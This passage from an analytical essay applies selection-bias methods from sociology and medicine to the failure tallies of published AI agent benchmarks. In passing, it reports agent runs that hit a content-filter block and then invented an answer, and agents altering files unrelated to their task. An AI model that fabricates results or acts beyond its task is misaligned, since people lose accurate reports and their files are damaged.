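Most of the decline over these four steps disappears. The transitions differ slightly from those in the larger survey because the veterans' records show only completed grades. After the first year of college, the coefficient is close to zero with or without the score, so ability doesn't explain the drop there. Mare also warned against putting much weight on any one estimate. The men took the test after most of their schooling, so the score is partly a result of staying in school, and the sample left out many men at both extremes of ability because they never served.

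### The reply from economics

In *Life Cycle Schooling and Dynamic Selection Bias*, Cameron and Heckman (1998) criticized the model itself. Examining evidence for five cohorts, they argued that it implicitly assumes pupils choose each next step without considering what it would let them do afterwards. Their second objection, which is more relevant to agents, was that the usual interpretation of the declining coefficients can be derived from the data only with arbitrary assumptions about how unobserved traits are distributed. They then built a model of forward-looking choice that accounts for the same data with fewer parameters and without those assumptions.

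So the decline accurately describes who continues in school, but it doesn't show that families' influence on a given child wanes. Cameron and Heckman (2001), studying racial and ethnic differences in college attendance, again treated high-school graduates as a selected group, because abler and more motivated people get further. Estimating the effect of family income on college entry, other things being equal, therefore also requires modeling who finishes high school.

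*Waning Coefficients?* (2012) reanalyzed Mare's 1973 survey data, correcting for selective attrition and for differences between transitions in how widely unobserved influences vary. Such differences can change logistic coefficients even when the underlying effect is constant. After both corrections, the effects of father's social status and mother's schooling no longer declined and appeared to increase. These results are less of a reversal than they may seem, because Mare had found the least regular or slowest decline for father's occupation and mother's schooling. He had suggested that encouragement from parents might matter more in the later years and offset some of the attrition.

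*Values and limitations of statistical models* (2011) concludes that every statistical solution to this problem needs extra information, either more data or more assumptions. A researcher can model the unobserved differences explicitly, or keep the simple model and treat its results as descriptive. *The consequences of unobserved heterogeneity in a sequential logit model* (Buis, 2011) offers a sensitivity analysis, which checks how much a conclusion depends on assumptions about the unobserved differences. The descriptive reading is enough for a developer who only wants to know what happened to the runs that reached a given stage.

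### Patients who would survive either way

In medicine, the early stage is survival, because quality of life can be measured only in living patients. Suppose 40 of every 100 seriously ill patients survive the year without treatment, and 32 of those 40 have a good quality of life. Treatment saves another 20 patients, who are much sicker, and only 4 of them have a good quality of life. It makes no difference to the first 40. Among survivors, 80% of untreated patients and 60% of treated patients have a good quality of life, so the treatment appears to lower that share by 20 percentage points, even though it saved 20 lives and harmed nobody.

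*Truncation by death in the sufficient cause framework* (Gonçalves, Yamamoto and Suzuki, 2026) shows in general terms that survivors can differ between the arms of a trial even if the treatment doesn't affect the quality of life of anyone who would have survived with or without it. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (García Meixide and Ríos Insua, 2026) goes further and counts the comparison of survivors among the analyses that have no defined causal target until someone refines the question.

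One way of refining it is to classify patients by what would happen to them under each treatment:

| | Would survive untreated | Would die untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Would survive treated | Always-survivor | Protected |
| Would die treated | Harmed | Doomed |

These four groups are principal strata. Treatment cannot move a patient from one to another, because the groups depend on both possible outcomes and not on the one that occurred. Wang, Zhou and Richardson (2016), in *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects with Outcomes Truncated by Death*, trace the idea of studying the always-survivors to James Robins in 1986, and the name to Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin, whose 2002 paper made the approach standard. Only always-survivors have a quality of life under both treatments, so only for them can we define the difference the treatment makes:

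SACE = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S(1) = S(0) = 1]

This is the survivor average causal effect. Y(1) and Y(0) are a patient's outcomes with and without treatment, and S equals 1 if the patient survives. In the example the effect is zero, as it should be.

The definition also applies in other fields. *A matching framework for truncation by death problems* (Zehavi and Nevo, 2021) mentions job training, where people without work have no wage to compare, and school programmes, where dropouts have no final results. When two agents are compared, the always-survivors are the tasks on which both would reach the stage in question. The "protected" tasks are those on which only the stronger agent would reach it, and the "harmed" tasks are those on which only the weaker agent would.

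### What it takes to estimate the effect

Nobody can tell which patients are always-survivors. A treated patient who is alive may be an always-survivor or someone the treatment saved, while an untreated patient who is alive may be an always-survivor or someone the treatment would have killed. Randomisation makes the strata equally common in both arms at the start, but it doesn't identify each patient's stratum.

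Researchers usually begin with monotonicity, the assumption that the treatment never causes a death. If so, there are no harmed patients, every untreated survivor is an always-survivor, and the survival rate in the untreated arm gives the share of always-survivors in the whole population. Wang, Zhou and Richardson find the assumption plausible for some observational studies, such as one on smoking and memory loss, where non-smoking is the protective treatment. They find it more doubtful for trials in acute disease, because a trial would usually be unethical if the researchers already believed that one arm helped patients survive.

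Even with monotonicity, the treated survivors are a mixture of always-survivors and protected patients, and the data don't show how outcomes differ between the two groups. Zehavi and Nevo therefore add the assumption that, among treated survivors with the same recorded characteristics, those who would have died untreated do as well on average as those who would have survived. Researchers can then pair each untreated survivor with a similar treated survivor and average the differences. For agents, the equivalent assumption is that, among tasks with the same recorded features, the stronger agent does as well on average in the later stage whether or not the weaker agent failed earlier. This is plausible if the recorded features capture difficulty well, but otherwise it assumes away the selection effect.

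Wang, Zhou and Richardson take another route, using a variable that helps to predict a patient's stratum but has no effect on the outcome within it. For the parking-permit task, this might be how awkward the login page is, provided that awkward logins don't go with awkward forms. Suppose that under monotonicity 80% of the forms the stronger agent reaches behind simple logins are ones the weaker agent would also reach, and 40% of those behind awkward logins. The stronger agent fails on 20% of the first set and 30% of the second. If a is its failure rate on the shared forms and b its rate on the others, then

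0.8a + 0.2b = 0.20
0.4a + 0.6b = 0.30

and so a = 0.15 and b = 0.40. The two login types mix the same two kinds of form in different proportions, which is enough to separate them. But if awkward logins also lead to harder forms within either kind, the answer is wrong, and these figures alone would give no warning.

Zehavi and Nevo report two common criticisms of the survivor effect. The always-survivors may be an unusual subset of the population, and the estimate relies on assumptions about combinations of outcomes that no trial can observe together. A doctor cannot tell whether a particular patient belongs to the group for which the estimate holds. Barnatchez, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time*, add that the group changes as a trial goes on. The effects at six and twelve months may therefore concern patients with quite different characteristics,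 and a difference between them need not mean that the effect changed for any patient. The researchers recommend publishing, with each estimate, how far the always-survivors differ from everyone who enrolled, which requires fewer assumptions than estimating the effect itself. A report on agents could likewise describe the shared tasks at each stage, since the tasks that both agents carry to stage 5 are probably easier than those they both carry to stage 2.

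One alternative is to give patients who die a score of zero and average over all patients. This estimates a well-defined effect, but it merges the effect on survival with the effect on quality of life. Overall success rates for agents are also well defined, but they merge avoiding early failures with performing well afterward. Another alternative, which Zehavi and Nevo also describe, is to imagine splitting the treatment into one component that affects survival and another that affects the outcome. The original trial can't test the assumptions behind this approach either, but a future trial that actually separated the components could prove them false.

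### Bounds instead of estimates

A researcher who doesn't trust the extra assumptions can still work out the range of effects that the data allow. Chen, Cui and Yang (2024), in *A unified framework for bounding causal effects*, review this work, which goes back to a 2003 paper by Junni Zhang and Donald Rubin. If P₁ and P₀ are the survival rates with and without treatment, the share of always-survivors has to lie between

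max(0, P₁ + P₀ − 1) and min(P₁, P₀)

Monotonicity puts it at the upper end, at P₀.

The economist David Lee used monotonicity in 2009 to study whether Job Corps, a US government training programme for young people, raised the wages of those who would have had work with or without it. A programme may also bring other people into work, and if their wages are low, they pull down the trainees' average. Suppose that 60% of the trainees have jobs and 50% of the control group. Then one in six of the working trainees has a job because of the programme, though we don't know which ones. Lee's method, known as trimming, removes the lowest-paid sixth to find the highest possible average wage for the rest, and the highest-paid sixth to find the lowest. Subtracting the control group's average wage from each gives the two bounds on the programme's effect. Lee proved that these bounds are sharp, meaning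 that no narrower range follows from the same data and assumptions.

The same reasoning works for agents, with failures in place of wages. Suppose that a weak agent reaches stage 2 on 40% of tasks and fails on 20% of those, while a strong agent reaches it on 80% and fails on 30% of those. The strong agent looks 10 points worse at stage 2. If it reaches stage 2 on every task where the weak agent does, then out of 100 tasks, both agents reach stage 2 on 40, and only the strong agent reaches it on another 40. The strong agent fails at stage 2 on 24 tasks. Its failure rate on the 40 shared tasks could be anywhere from 0%, if none of those 24 tasks are shared, to 60%, if all of them are. The weak agent's rate on the shared tasks is 20%, so the strong agent's true rate on them is somewhere between 20 points lower and 40 points higher.

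If the weak agent reached 70% of the tasks instead, the strong agent would reach only 10 tasks that the weak agent did not. At least 14 of the strong agent's 24 failures would then be on the 70 shared tasks, so its failure rate there would be between 20% and 34%, which is 0 to about 14 points higher than the weak agent's. The strong agent therefore could not be better at stage 2 on the shared tasks.

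How much of this depends on the assumption about overlap? The table gives the range for the strong agent's failure rate minus the weak agent's, in percentage points, under assumptions of increasing strength:

| Assumption | Weak agent reaches 40% | Weak agent reaches 70% |
|---|---|---|
| None about which tasks they share | −40 to +100 | −28 to +48 |
| Tasks that one agent reaches are at least as likely as others to be reached by the other | −25 to +75 | −25 to +43 |
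| The strong agent reaches every task the weak one does | −20 to +40 | 0 to +14 |
| The same, and the strong agent fails no more often on shared tasks than on its others | −20 to +10 | 0 to +10 |

The second row adapts a weaker form of monotonicity that Wang, Zhou and Richardson propose for trials in which neither treatment is obviously safer. The last row adds a dominance assumption, which Chen and colleagues list among the usual ways of tightening bounds. This assumption seems reasonable for agents if early and late difficulties are positively correlated, but it is wrong if they are inversely related.

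Recorded difficulty can also narrow the range. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. The weak agent reaches stage 2 on 72% of the easy tasks and 8% of the hard ones, while the strong agent reaches it on 80% of each. At stage 2, the strong agent fails on 10% of the easy tasks it reaches and 50% of the hard ones. The totals match the first case, with the weak agent reaching stage 2 on 40% of tasks, the strong agent reaching it on 80%, and the strong agent failing on 30% of those it reaches. But most of the strong agent's failures are on hard tasks, and the weak agent reaches few of those. If monotonicity holds in both groups, the strong agent therefore fails on at most 20% of the shared tasks. The range for the difference in failure rates (strong minus weak) shrinks from −20 to +40 percentage points to −20 to 0, so the strong agent no longer appears weaker at stage 2.

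The building-to-building robot missions in the previous section are a real example. The fixed chain reached the outdoor route on 52 missions and failed there on 17. The MODULAR-Agent reached it on 79 and failed on 16. If those 79 missions include all 52 that the chain reached, the MODULAR-Agent failed on at most 16 of the shared missions, so its failure rate on them was between 2 and 33 points lower than the chain's. That favours the MODULAR-Agent, but the smallest difference is a single mission, and the bounds don't account for chance. For finding the object, where the two failure rates were almost equal, the MODULAR-Agent's rate on the shared missions could be anywhere from 50 points lower to 20 points higher than the chain's, so the comparison is inconclusive.

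### Giving the same task to both agents

These ranges are wide because they rely on totals. Medical researchers have little choice but to use totals, because each patient in an ordinary trial gets one treatment and the outcome under the other is unknown. An evaluator can give both agents the same tasks from the same starting states and see on which tasks both reached stage 2, without assuming anything about overlap. Publishing results task by task lets readers do this too, instead of relying on bounds calculated from totals.

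Evaluators can also repeat the experiment. An agent may pass a login on one attempt and fail on the next, so a single run per task does not show which tasks it can carry to stage 2. With ten runs per task, the evaluator might find that the weak agent reaches a particular form three times and the strong agent nine times. Each task then has a pair of probabilities, one for each agent, instead of a place in one of the four strata. The evaluator can check whether the strong agent gets through at least as often on every task instead of assuming monotonicity. Because the weak agent's three runs and the strong agent's nine reach the same form, its difficulty no longer favours either agent, although what each agent did on the way there may still matter. On tasks where the weak agent never gets through, however, more runs of the same kind will not reveal how it would have handled the form.

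## Tallies of failed runs

Most published comparisons of how agents fail are tallies of failed runs that don't record which stages each agent reached on each task. The usual finding is that weaker models misuse tools or get stuck, while stronger models finish the task but get it wrong. One exception is *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), which found the same leading failure modes in small and frontier models.

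### A hierarchy without counts

Ritchie and colleagues sorted failures into five levels, from most basic to most advanced: tool use (calling the right tool with the right arguments), planning, adaptability (changing course when a step doesn't work), groundedness (keeping to the facts at hand) and common-sense reasoning (inferring what the instructions leave unsaid). The models attempted the 150 tasks with the same tools and no limit on tool calls. GPT-5.2 completed 61% of them, GPT-5 57%, and Amazon's Nova 1 Pro 4%. In an earlier post, Surge AI, which built the test, placed GPT-4o, Mistral Medium and Nova Pro at the two lowest levels, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 at adaptability, Kimi K2 Turbo at groundedness, and GPT-5 at common sense.

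Neither publication gives the number of failures at any level, and Ritchie and colleagues leave that count to future work. Without it, we can infer little about a model's common sense from the statement that it fails mainly at tool use and planning. Nova 1 Pro failed about 144 tasks and GPT-5 about 65. Even if all of GPT-5's failures were lapses of common sense, Nova could have had just as many and still failed mostly for other reasons (79 of 144 tasks).

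The published examples are more informative than the levels. In one task, the agent had to list the customers who had ordered a recalled product in August, including those with fulfilled, paid or pending orders. Nova Pro and Mistral Medium did not look up the product's ID and put its name in the ID field instead. GPT-4o found the ID but then searched only for fulfilled orders. An order search with an invalid ID is useless whichever order statuses it includes, so we learn little about whether Nova Pro and Mistral Medium would have handled the rest of the task better than GPT-4o did.

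Another example suggests a real difference between the models. A customer asked about graphics cards made by "Vortex Labs", which the shop's database spelled as one word. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 Max searched for the two-word name, found nothing, and told the customer that the shop didn't stock the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the same empty result but tried other searches. All four models had reached the same point, so earlier failures can't explain why they acted differently there, though this is only one task.

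Some lapses of common sense don't depend on earlier stages. A customer who wanted a new graphics card wrote that the name on her account "should be set to Sarah Kim", and GPT-5 took this as a request to change the name instead of using it to identify her. Any model that read the message could have made that mistake, so it would be useful to know how many of the weaker ones did. Assigning a failure to a level also takes judgement. When GPT-5 looked for likely gamers by going through a month of orders one day at a time, Ritchie and colleagues classed this as a failure of common sense, but it could as easily count as poor planning.

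### Converting shares into rates

Where a study reports success rates as well as failure shares, we can check whether a type of error became more frequent or only made up more of what remained. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SheetMind*, ran a spreadsheet agent on the same 221 tasks with three OpenAI models, keeping the harness the same. A program compared each finished workbook with a reference copy, and each failure got one label. The upper rows of this table are their results, and the last three rows follow from them:

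| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 42.1% | 58.4% | 61.1% |
| Tasks failed | 128 | 92 | 86 |
| Never finished, share of failures | 59% | 42% | 30% |
| Wrong values, share of failures | 24% | 28% | 34% |
| Never finished, per 100 tasks | 34 | 18 | 12 |
| Wrong values, per 100 tasks | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| Other failures, per 100 tasks | 10 | 12 | 14 |

Wrong values rose from 24% to 34% of failures, but they did not become more frequent. They caused failures in about 31 of GPT-3.5's tasks, 26 of GPT-5-mini's and 29 of GPT-5's. Their share grew because the number of runs that never finished fell by about two thirds. Chen and colleagues conclude that as models get stronger, silent errors in the content make up more of the failures that remain. That is correct, but a reader could easily take it to mean that stronger models make more such errors.

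A steady rate per attempted task doesn't show that the models are equally good at getting values right, either. About 76 of GPT-3.5's failed runs never finished, and nobody knows how many would otherwise have ended in wrong values. If GPT-3.5 had never got stuck, wrong values could have caused 14 to 48 of every 100 tasks to fail. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives 13 to 25. The ranges overlap, so the tally doesn't show which model is more prone to the error.

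Dividing by the number of finished runs would not fix the problem. GPT-3.5 solved 42% of the tasks but reported completion on only about 16%, so it must often have produced a correct workbook without reporting that it had finished.

The 83 tasks that both GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini failed give one direct sign that some errors replaced others. GPT-5-mini failed only nine other tasks, so at least 30 of its 39 unfinished runs were on those 83 tasks. GPT-5 had only about 26 unfinished runs in total, so on at least four of the shared tasks, GPT-5-mini got stuck and GPT-5 failed in some other way. We would expect this if getting stuck had been hiding later errors, although GPT-5 may have taken a different route.

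The harness can also change the mix of failures. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a manager agent that split each request into subtasks, each with its own share of the step budget, silent errors fell from 33% to 25% of all tasks. Visible failures, mostly unfinished runs, rose from 12% to 19%, and the success rate barely changed. The model and the tasks were the same, so a difference of this size between two agents need not come from their models. Because these figures are percentages of all tasks, readers can also see that the fall in silent errors was mostly offset by a rise in visible failures rather than in successes.

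### Repeated actions and abandoned tasks

An older comparison shows when a share can be trusted without any conversion. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, sampled 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by o1, both now long superseded, and sorted them by hand. The study came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Each run got one label:

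| | GPT-4, runs | o1, runs | GPT-4, share without repeated actions | o1, share without repeated actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated a failed action | 12 | 2 | | |
| Abandoned the task too early | 8 | 16 | 42% | 53% |
| Wrong arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 | 32% | 23% |
| Poor plan or choice of tool | 4 | 6 | 21% | 20% |
| Other | 1 | 1 | 5% | 3% |

Repeated actions accounted for 39% of GPT-4's failures and 6% of o1's. A failure mode's rate per attempt is its share of failures multiplied by the total failure rate. Sampling error aside, repetition must have ended a smaller share of o1's attempts, since o1 also failed less often overall. When a mode's share rises while the total failure rate falls, as with wrong values in spreadsheets, its rate per attempt can rise or fall.

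For example, abandoned tasks rose from 26% to 50% of failures. Much of this increase is arithmetic, because repeated actions, previously a large category, had almost disappeared. Without repeated actions, the increase is from 42% to 53%, and with only 19 and 30 runs left, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The remaining categories barely change.

Kwa and colleagues add that o1 solved more of the tasks, so its failures came from harder ones. They suggest that either this or some peculiarity of o1 may explain the abandoned tasks. The two models also ran in different harnesses. GPT-4's harness carried out the one command the model wrote at each step. Because o1 had seemed to struggle as an agent, the researchers gave it a harness in which it proposed six commands, scored them, and ran the best. An agent that compares six options has more chances to avoid repeating a failed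 command, so part of the improvement may come from the harness.

### When the stronger model makes the error more often

The tally by Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, seems at first to be the clearest case of strong models failing on substance and weak ones on technique. Their agents had to resolve issues in real software repositories by submitting a patch (a set of changes to the code) that passed the project's tests. GPT-5 then read the last 20 turns of each failed run and chose one failure mode. The shares below are fractions of all the labelled failures, and the table omits smaller categories:

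| | Tasks solved | Wrong solution | Syntax error | Tool error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.3% | 19% | 9% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 36% | 24% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 10% | 3% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 18% | 31% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 33% | 26% | 28% |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.4% | 12% | 23% | 44% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that top models are capable agents held back by complex problems, while weaker models struggle with syntax, formatting and tools. Opus 4.1 and Qwen3 32B fit this description, but the table as a whole does not. GPT-5 solved the most tasks but had by far the largest share of tool errors. GPT-4o solved about a fifth as many tasks as Opus, but wrong solutions were the most common failure for both, at nearly the same share. Sonnet 4 failed mostly by filling up its context or reading files endlessly. Models differ in ways that have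 little to do with their tier, so comparing one strong model with one weak one can give opposite results depending on the pair.

For Opus and Qwen, converting the tallies to rates gives a different result from the spreadsheet study. Opus, the stronger model, did produce wrong solutions more often, on about 28 of every 100 tasks it attempted, compared with about 11 of every 100 for Qwen.

But Qwen had fewer opportunities to submit a wrong solution. About half of its failed runs ended without a patch, and nearly half of the failed patches it submitted had a syntax error. Each run got only one label, so those patches couldn't also be labeled wrong solutions. If we count only submitted patches without a syntax error, and assume that every solved task had such a patch, wrong solutions make up about 45% for Opus and 41% for Qwen. If we also exclude patches to the wrong file, the figures are 48%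 and 64%, and Qwen looks worse. Which model is more prone to wrong solutions therefore depends on what we think a run must get right before we can judge its solution.

These rates are approximate, since the number of labelled failures doesn't match the number of unsolved tasks. GPT-4o, for example, has 789 labelled failures on a set of 731 tasks.

*WorldBench* (2026) shows a more regular pattern. Nine models each made one attempt at 1,600 office tasks, such as updating a spreadsheet and sending an email about it. Wrong output was the largest category for the stronger models, while the smallest models most often ran into the 30-step limit, which accounted for up to 43% of EuroLLM-9B's failures. Raising the limit to 50 steps increased EuroLLM's success rate only from 10.8% to 11.9%, because the agents spent the extra steps rereading files and making useless edits. The limit was therefore not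 the main obstacle, though we still don't know what output the model would have produced if it had stopped doing this.

The same benchmark shows how a count can make a careless agent look careful. A run succeeds only if it completes the task and leaves every unrelated file untouched. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 59.3% of the tasks, and 49.2% without damaging other files. EuroLLM completed 21.5%, and 10.8% without damage. Each model therefore lost between 10 and 11 successes per 100 tasks to damage, yet EuroLLM altered unrelated files in half of all its runs and Gemini in fewer than a fifth. Most of EuroLLM's damage happened in runs that failed the task anyway, so it didn't reduce the number of successes. Among completed tasks, EuroLLM had damaged other files in 50% and Gemini in 17%.

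### How labelling rules change the mix

The judge in *SWE-Bench Pro* was given only the last 20 turns of each run. Deng and colleagues chose 20 because the labels matched human judgements better than with 10 or 40. But a judge that sees only the end will tend to describe how the run finished, not where it first went wrong. If an agent misreads the issue in turn 5 and submits a useless patch in turn 45, the likely label is a wrong solution. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traced errors to their origin in 95 failed runs of other systems and found that, in the larger of its two collections, the typical error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In a 50-turn run, that would be turn 9, and the judge would see only turns 31 to 50.

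If each run gets only one label, someone also has to decide which label to use when two apply. Bozoğlan, Gündoğdu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this choice matters in *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent*. They tested 40 models, nearly all open models running on a laptop, with the agent of a database program they contribute to. They sorted 2,100 failed runs into four classes. In "clock" failures, the run hit a time or turn limit. In "capability" failures, the model never used a tool. In "verification" failures, it filed a report that the server rejected, and in "transport" failures, it used tools but never got a result through.

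A run that times out before using any tool is both a clock failure and a capability failure, so the tally depends on which class takes precedence. If clock takes precedence, capability accounts for 17.3% of the failures and is the smallest class. If capability takes precedence, it accounts for 24.3% and is the second largest. The effect may be larger, since the paper counts 231 runs that fit both definitions but only 147 of them change class in its table. If all 231 changed class, capability would account for 28%.

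Bozoğlan and colleagues prefer to put "clock" first because 225 of the 231 runs had produced no text either, which suggests that the model never got started. They had found that, without a context limit, a 7.1 GB model could take up 51 GB of the laptop's 64 GB of memory. A small model timed out in all five of its planning runs under these conditions but passed all five when its context was limited. Counting such runs as capability failures would wrongly attribute a problem with the machine to the model.

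They also excluded planning-only runs. Those runs had no tools, so they could not count as transport failures, and including them would have inflated the other classes. The same distortion can occur when two agents attempt different tasks, if one agent's tasks make some failure modes impossible.

*WorldBench* gives a similar hint about precedence. EuroLLM hit the step limit in 58% of its runs, but failures with that label make up only about 38% of runs. Successful runs can't account for the whole difference, so in at least 9 of every 100 runs, the model hit the limit, failed, and got some other label.

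Some causes of failure have no label. The 25 runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that ended in a blocked request and an invented answer all came from the "hand-crafted" half of Who&When, a public collection of failed runs by teams of agents. In this half, a coordinating agent directs helpers that browse the web, read files and write code. A search of the raw transcripts showed that the model provider's content filter had stopped 26 of the 58 runs (45%) by rejecting a request from the coordinator. In the 25 with invented answers, human annotators blamed the coordinator four times and a helper, usually the one that browses the web, 21 times.

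The annotators had to name a responsible agent, so they could not record that the provider had ended the run. Standard lists of failure modes have no entry for it either. The search found no such crash in the other half of the collection, 126 runs by automatically assembled teams. Comparing the two systems by which agent was to blame would therefore partly measure how often a content filter intervened. Such a crash also cuts the run short, though some of these runs may already have been unrecoverable.

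### Choosing what to repair

Tallies are most useful for deciding what to fix next in a single agent. The database study is a good example because Bozoğlan and colleagues went on to make the repairs. Transport was the largest class, with 36% of the failures, and 69% of the 14,008 tool calls the server refused were attempts to file a report. From these figures, the team knew where to look but couldn't tell what was wrong, because the logs contained the reason for each refusal but not what the model had sent.

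They recorded the refused calls and found that models had often supplied the right information under the wrong field name. In one case the server was at fault. It required a field in one tool, told the model to remove the same field from a related tool, and then failed the run because the field was missing. After they made five changes to the server and none to the models, all six models they retested improved, by 6 to 21 successes in about 30 runs.

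Part of this gain may not be due to the repairs. The team had chosen the models for retesting because they had scored low, and low scores tend to rise on a second measurement. Some of the earlier results also combined runs from different days and settings. Repairing a common failure did not always bring a clear gain. The team had found 27 runs in which the model wrote out a complete tool call as ordinary text instead of making the call, but the repair for this made no clear difference when tested on its own.

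A failure mode can also be too broad to suggest a repair. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* assigned the mode "incorrect verification" to 44 runs in which some check had approved a bad result. The original error was a wrong decision in 16 of these runs and an invented fact in another 16. The rest began with garbled handovers, misread observations or faulty instructions. A team trying to improve verification would need to know which of these errors its checks had missed.

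Tallies are much less reliable as descriptions of models in general. If we treat the 2,100 database failures as independent, the 95% interval for the capability class is about 16% to 19%. But each model has its own typical failures, and when Bozoğlan and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole models, the interval widened to between 7% and 31%. A different selection of models could have produced quite a different mix of failures.

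A tally also can't show what an agent would do beyond the point where it usually fails. Before the repairs, the model cogito:8b failed all 30 of its runs, while granite4.2:3b succeeded in 21. Afterwards, cogito:8b succeeded in 21 and granite4.2:3b in 28. Most of the earlier gap between them had come from an obstacle in the server.

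## Stage records of software agents

Some studies of software agents record how far each run got, or publish enough data to work it out, so we can compare failure rates among runs that reached the same stage. In studies of coding agents, when stronger models fail, they tend to fail at writing a correct fix, while weaker models more often fail at finding the code that needs fixing. But among the runs that get as far as writing a fix, the stronger models fail less often.

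### Finding the code and fixing it

*Coherence Collapse* covers 16,758 runs by seven language models in three harnesses. Many of the runs are on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects. Each bug comes with a known correct fix, called the reference patch, and tests that a new fix has to pass.

To find out how far a failed run got, a program compares it with the reference patch. It calculates three kinds of recall: the fraction of the changed files that the agent opened, the fraction of the changed functions that it saw, and the fraction of those functions that it edited. The first recall below 0.5 determines the stage at which the run failed:

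| Stage | A run fails here if the agent |
|---|---|
| Search | opened fewer than half of the changed files |
| Read | opened enough files but saw fewer than half of the changed functions |
| Edit target | saw enough functions but edited fewer than half of them |
| Edit quality | edited enough of the right functions, but the tests still failed |

In the SWE-Agent harness, five of the seven models had between 65% and 69% of their failures at edit quality. GPT-5 was one of them, with 68% of its 163 classified failures at that stage, compared with 38% of 362 for Qwen3-32B, a much weaker model. The paper concludes that trouble finding the code cannot by itself explain the failures of capable models. But GPT-5's higher share doesn't mean that it writes worse fixes than Qwen3-32B.

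The paper's appendix also gives pass rates, so we can convert these shares into failure rates per stage reached. GPT-5 solved 66.0% of the 500 tasks, which is 330. Its edit-quality failures are 68.1% of 163, which is 111. If every solved task also passed the first three stages, then 330 + 111 = 441 runs reached edit quality, and 25% of them failed there. Qwen3-32B solved 14.8% of the tasks, or 74, and its edit-quality failures are 37.6% of 362, or 136. So 210 of its runs reached edit quality, and 65% of those failed. The same steps give the other rows:

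| Stage | GPT-5: failed / reached | Share of its failures | Qwen3-32B: failed / reached | Share of its failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 11 / 493 (2%) | 7% | 93 / 436 (21%) | 26% |
| Read | 7 / 482 (1%) | 4% | 34 / 343 (10%) | 9% |
| Edit target | 34 / 475 (7%) | 21% | 99 / 309 (32%) | 27% |
| Edit quality | 111 / 441 (25%) | 68% | 136 / 210 (65%) | 38% |

GPT-5 fails less often than the other model at every stage. Edit quality is the hardest stage for both models, and it accounts for most of GPT-5's failures because so few of its runs fail earlier.

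Agents with nearly equal shares of their failures at one stage can also fail there at very different rates. Edit quality accounted for 65% of Qwen3-235B's failures, almost the same share as for GPT-5, but Qwen3-235B failed in 42% of the runs that reached that stage.

The same problem affects a finer analysis in the paper, which sorts 914 edit-quality failures by what went wrong. Semantic errors, where the agent works in the right place but gets the logic wrong, make up between 27% and 37% of each model's edit-quality failures. The paper suggests that this stable share reflects task difficulty rather than model ability. But among runs that reached the edit-quality stage, the weaker model, Qwen3-32B, made these errors about twice as often as GPT-5 (37 of 210 runs, or 18%, compared with 38 of 441, or 9%).

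### How robust the recalculation is

The rates depend on several assumptions, though none of them seems able to close a gap of 40 percentage points.

One assumption is that successful runs pass every stage. Some don't, because an agent can fix a bug by changing different code, or only part of the code that the reference patch changes. In the paper, 106 of the successful runs examined (8.6%) had an edit recall below 0.8. Leaving out the same fraction of each model's successes would raise the edit-quality failure rates slightly, to 27% for GPT-5 and 67% for Qwen3-32B. Such cases are fairly rare. On 94% of 350 tasks that at least two models solved, all the successful models changed exactly the same functions.

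The table also leaves out 7 failed GPT-5 runs and 64 failed Qwen3-32B runs from which the researchers couldn't extract all the measurements. Because these runs all failed, including them couldn't improve either model's measured edit quality. If they all reached that stage, the rates would be 26% and 73%.

The exclusions matter more for Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, because about 180 of its failed runs are missing. Only 6 of its classified failures are at the edit target stage, or 3% of the classified failures and successful runs that reached that stage. GPT-5's rate is higher, at 7%, but the missing runs could easily reverse the comparison.

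The pass rate may also be wrong. Judging by other tables in the appendix, the rows for Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B seem to be swapped. If so, Qwen3-32B solved 13.2% of the tasks, and its failure rate at edit quality was 67%.

Moving the recall threshold to 0.3 or 0.7 changes many labels. At 0.7, GPT-5 has 30 search failures instead of 11. But the failure rate at edit quality stays between 22% and 26% for GPT-5 and between 62% and 65% for Qwen3-32B.

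The choice of which code counts as relevant makes a much bigger difference. When the researchers also counted files that call the changed code or are called by it, 4,379 failed runs moved from later stages to search. Even in successful runs, agents rarely open all of these files, so under this broader definition it would no longer be reasonable to assume that successful runs pass every stage.

Task mix probably makes the gap look smaller than it is, because GPT-5 reached edit quality on more than twice as many tasks as Qwen3-32B, presumably including many harder ones. If hard-to-find bugs were easier to fix, the bias would favour GPT-5 instead. But task mix alone cannot explain the gap if GPT-5 reached edit quality on all 210 tasks where Qwen3-32B did. Even if all 111 of GPT-5's failures were among those tasks, it would have failed on 53% of them, compared with Qwen3-32B's 65%.

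The pattern also appears on PolyBench Verified, a set of 382 tasks in four programming languages. Edit quality accounts for 31% of GPT-5's failures there and 12% of Qwen3-32B's. But if we count every unclassified run as a success, which gives the lowest possible failure rates, GPT-5 failed in 27% of the runs that reached the edit quality stage and Qwen3-32B in 49%.

Qwen3-8B is an extreme case. Of its 353 classified failures on PolyBench, 350 were at search and none were at edit quality. It never used the editing tools, so anyone looking only for failed fixes would find nothing wrong with it.

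### Larger models and changes to the harness

In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran three sizes of the model Nemotron-3 on the same 500 bugs. They used a language model to label each failed run with the earliest stage that the agent hadn't completed correctly. The four stages were finding the file, finding the lines, writing the patch, and verifying it. On a sample of 50 failed runs, the labels matched those of human annotators 87.5% to 100% of the time, depending on the annotator.

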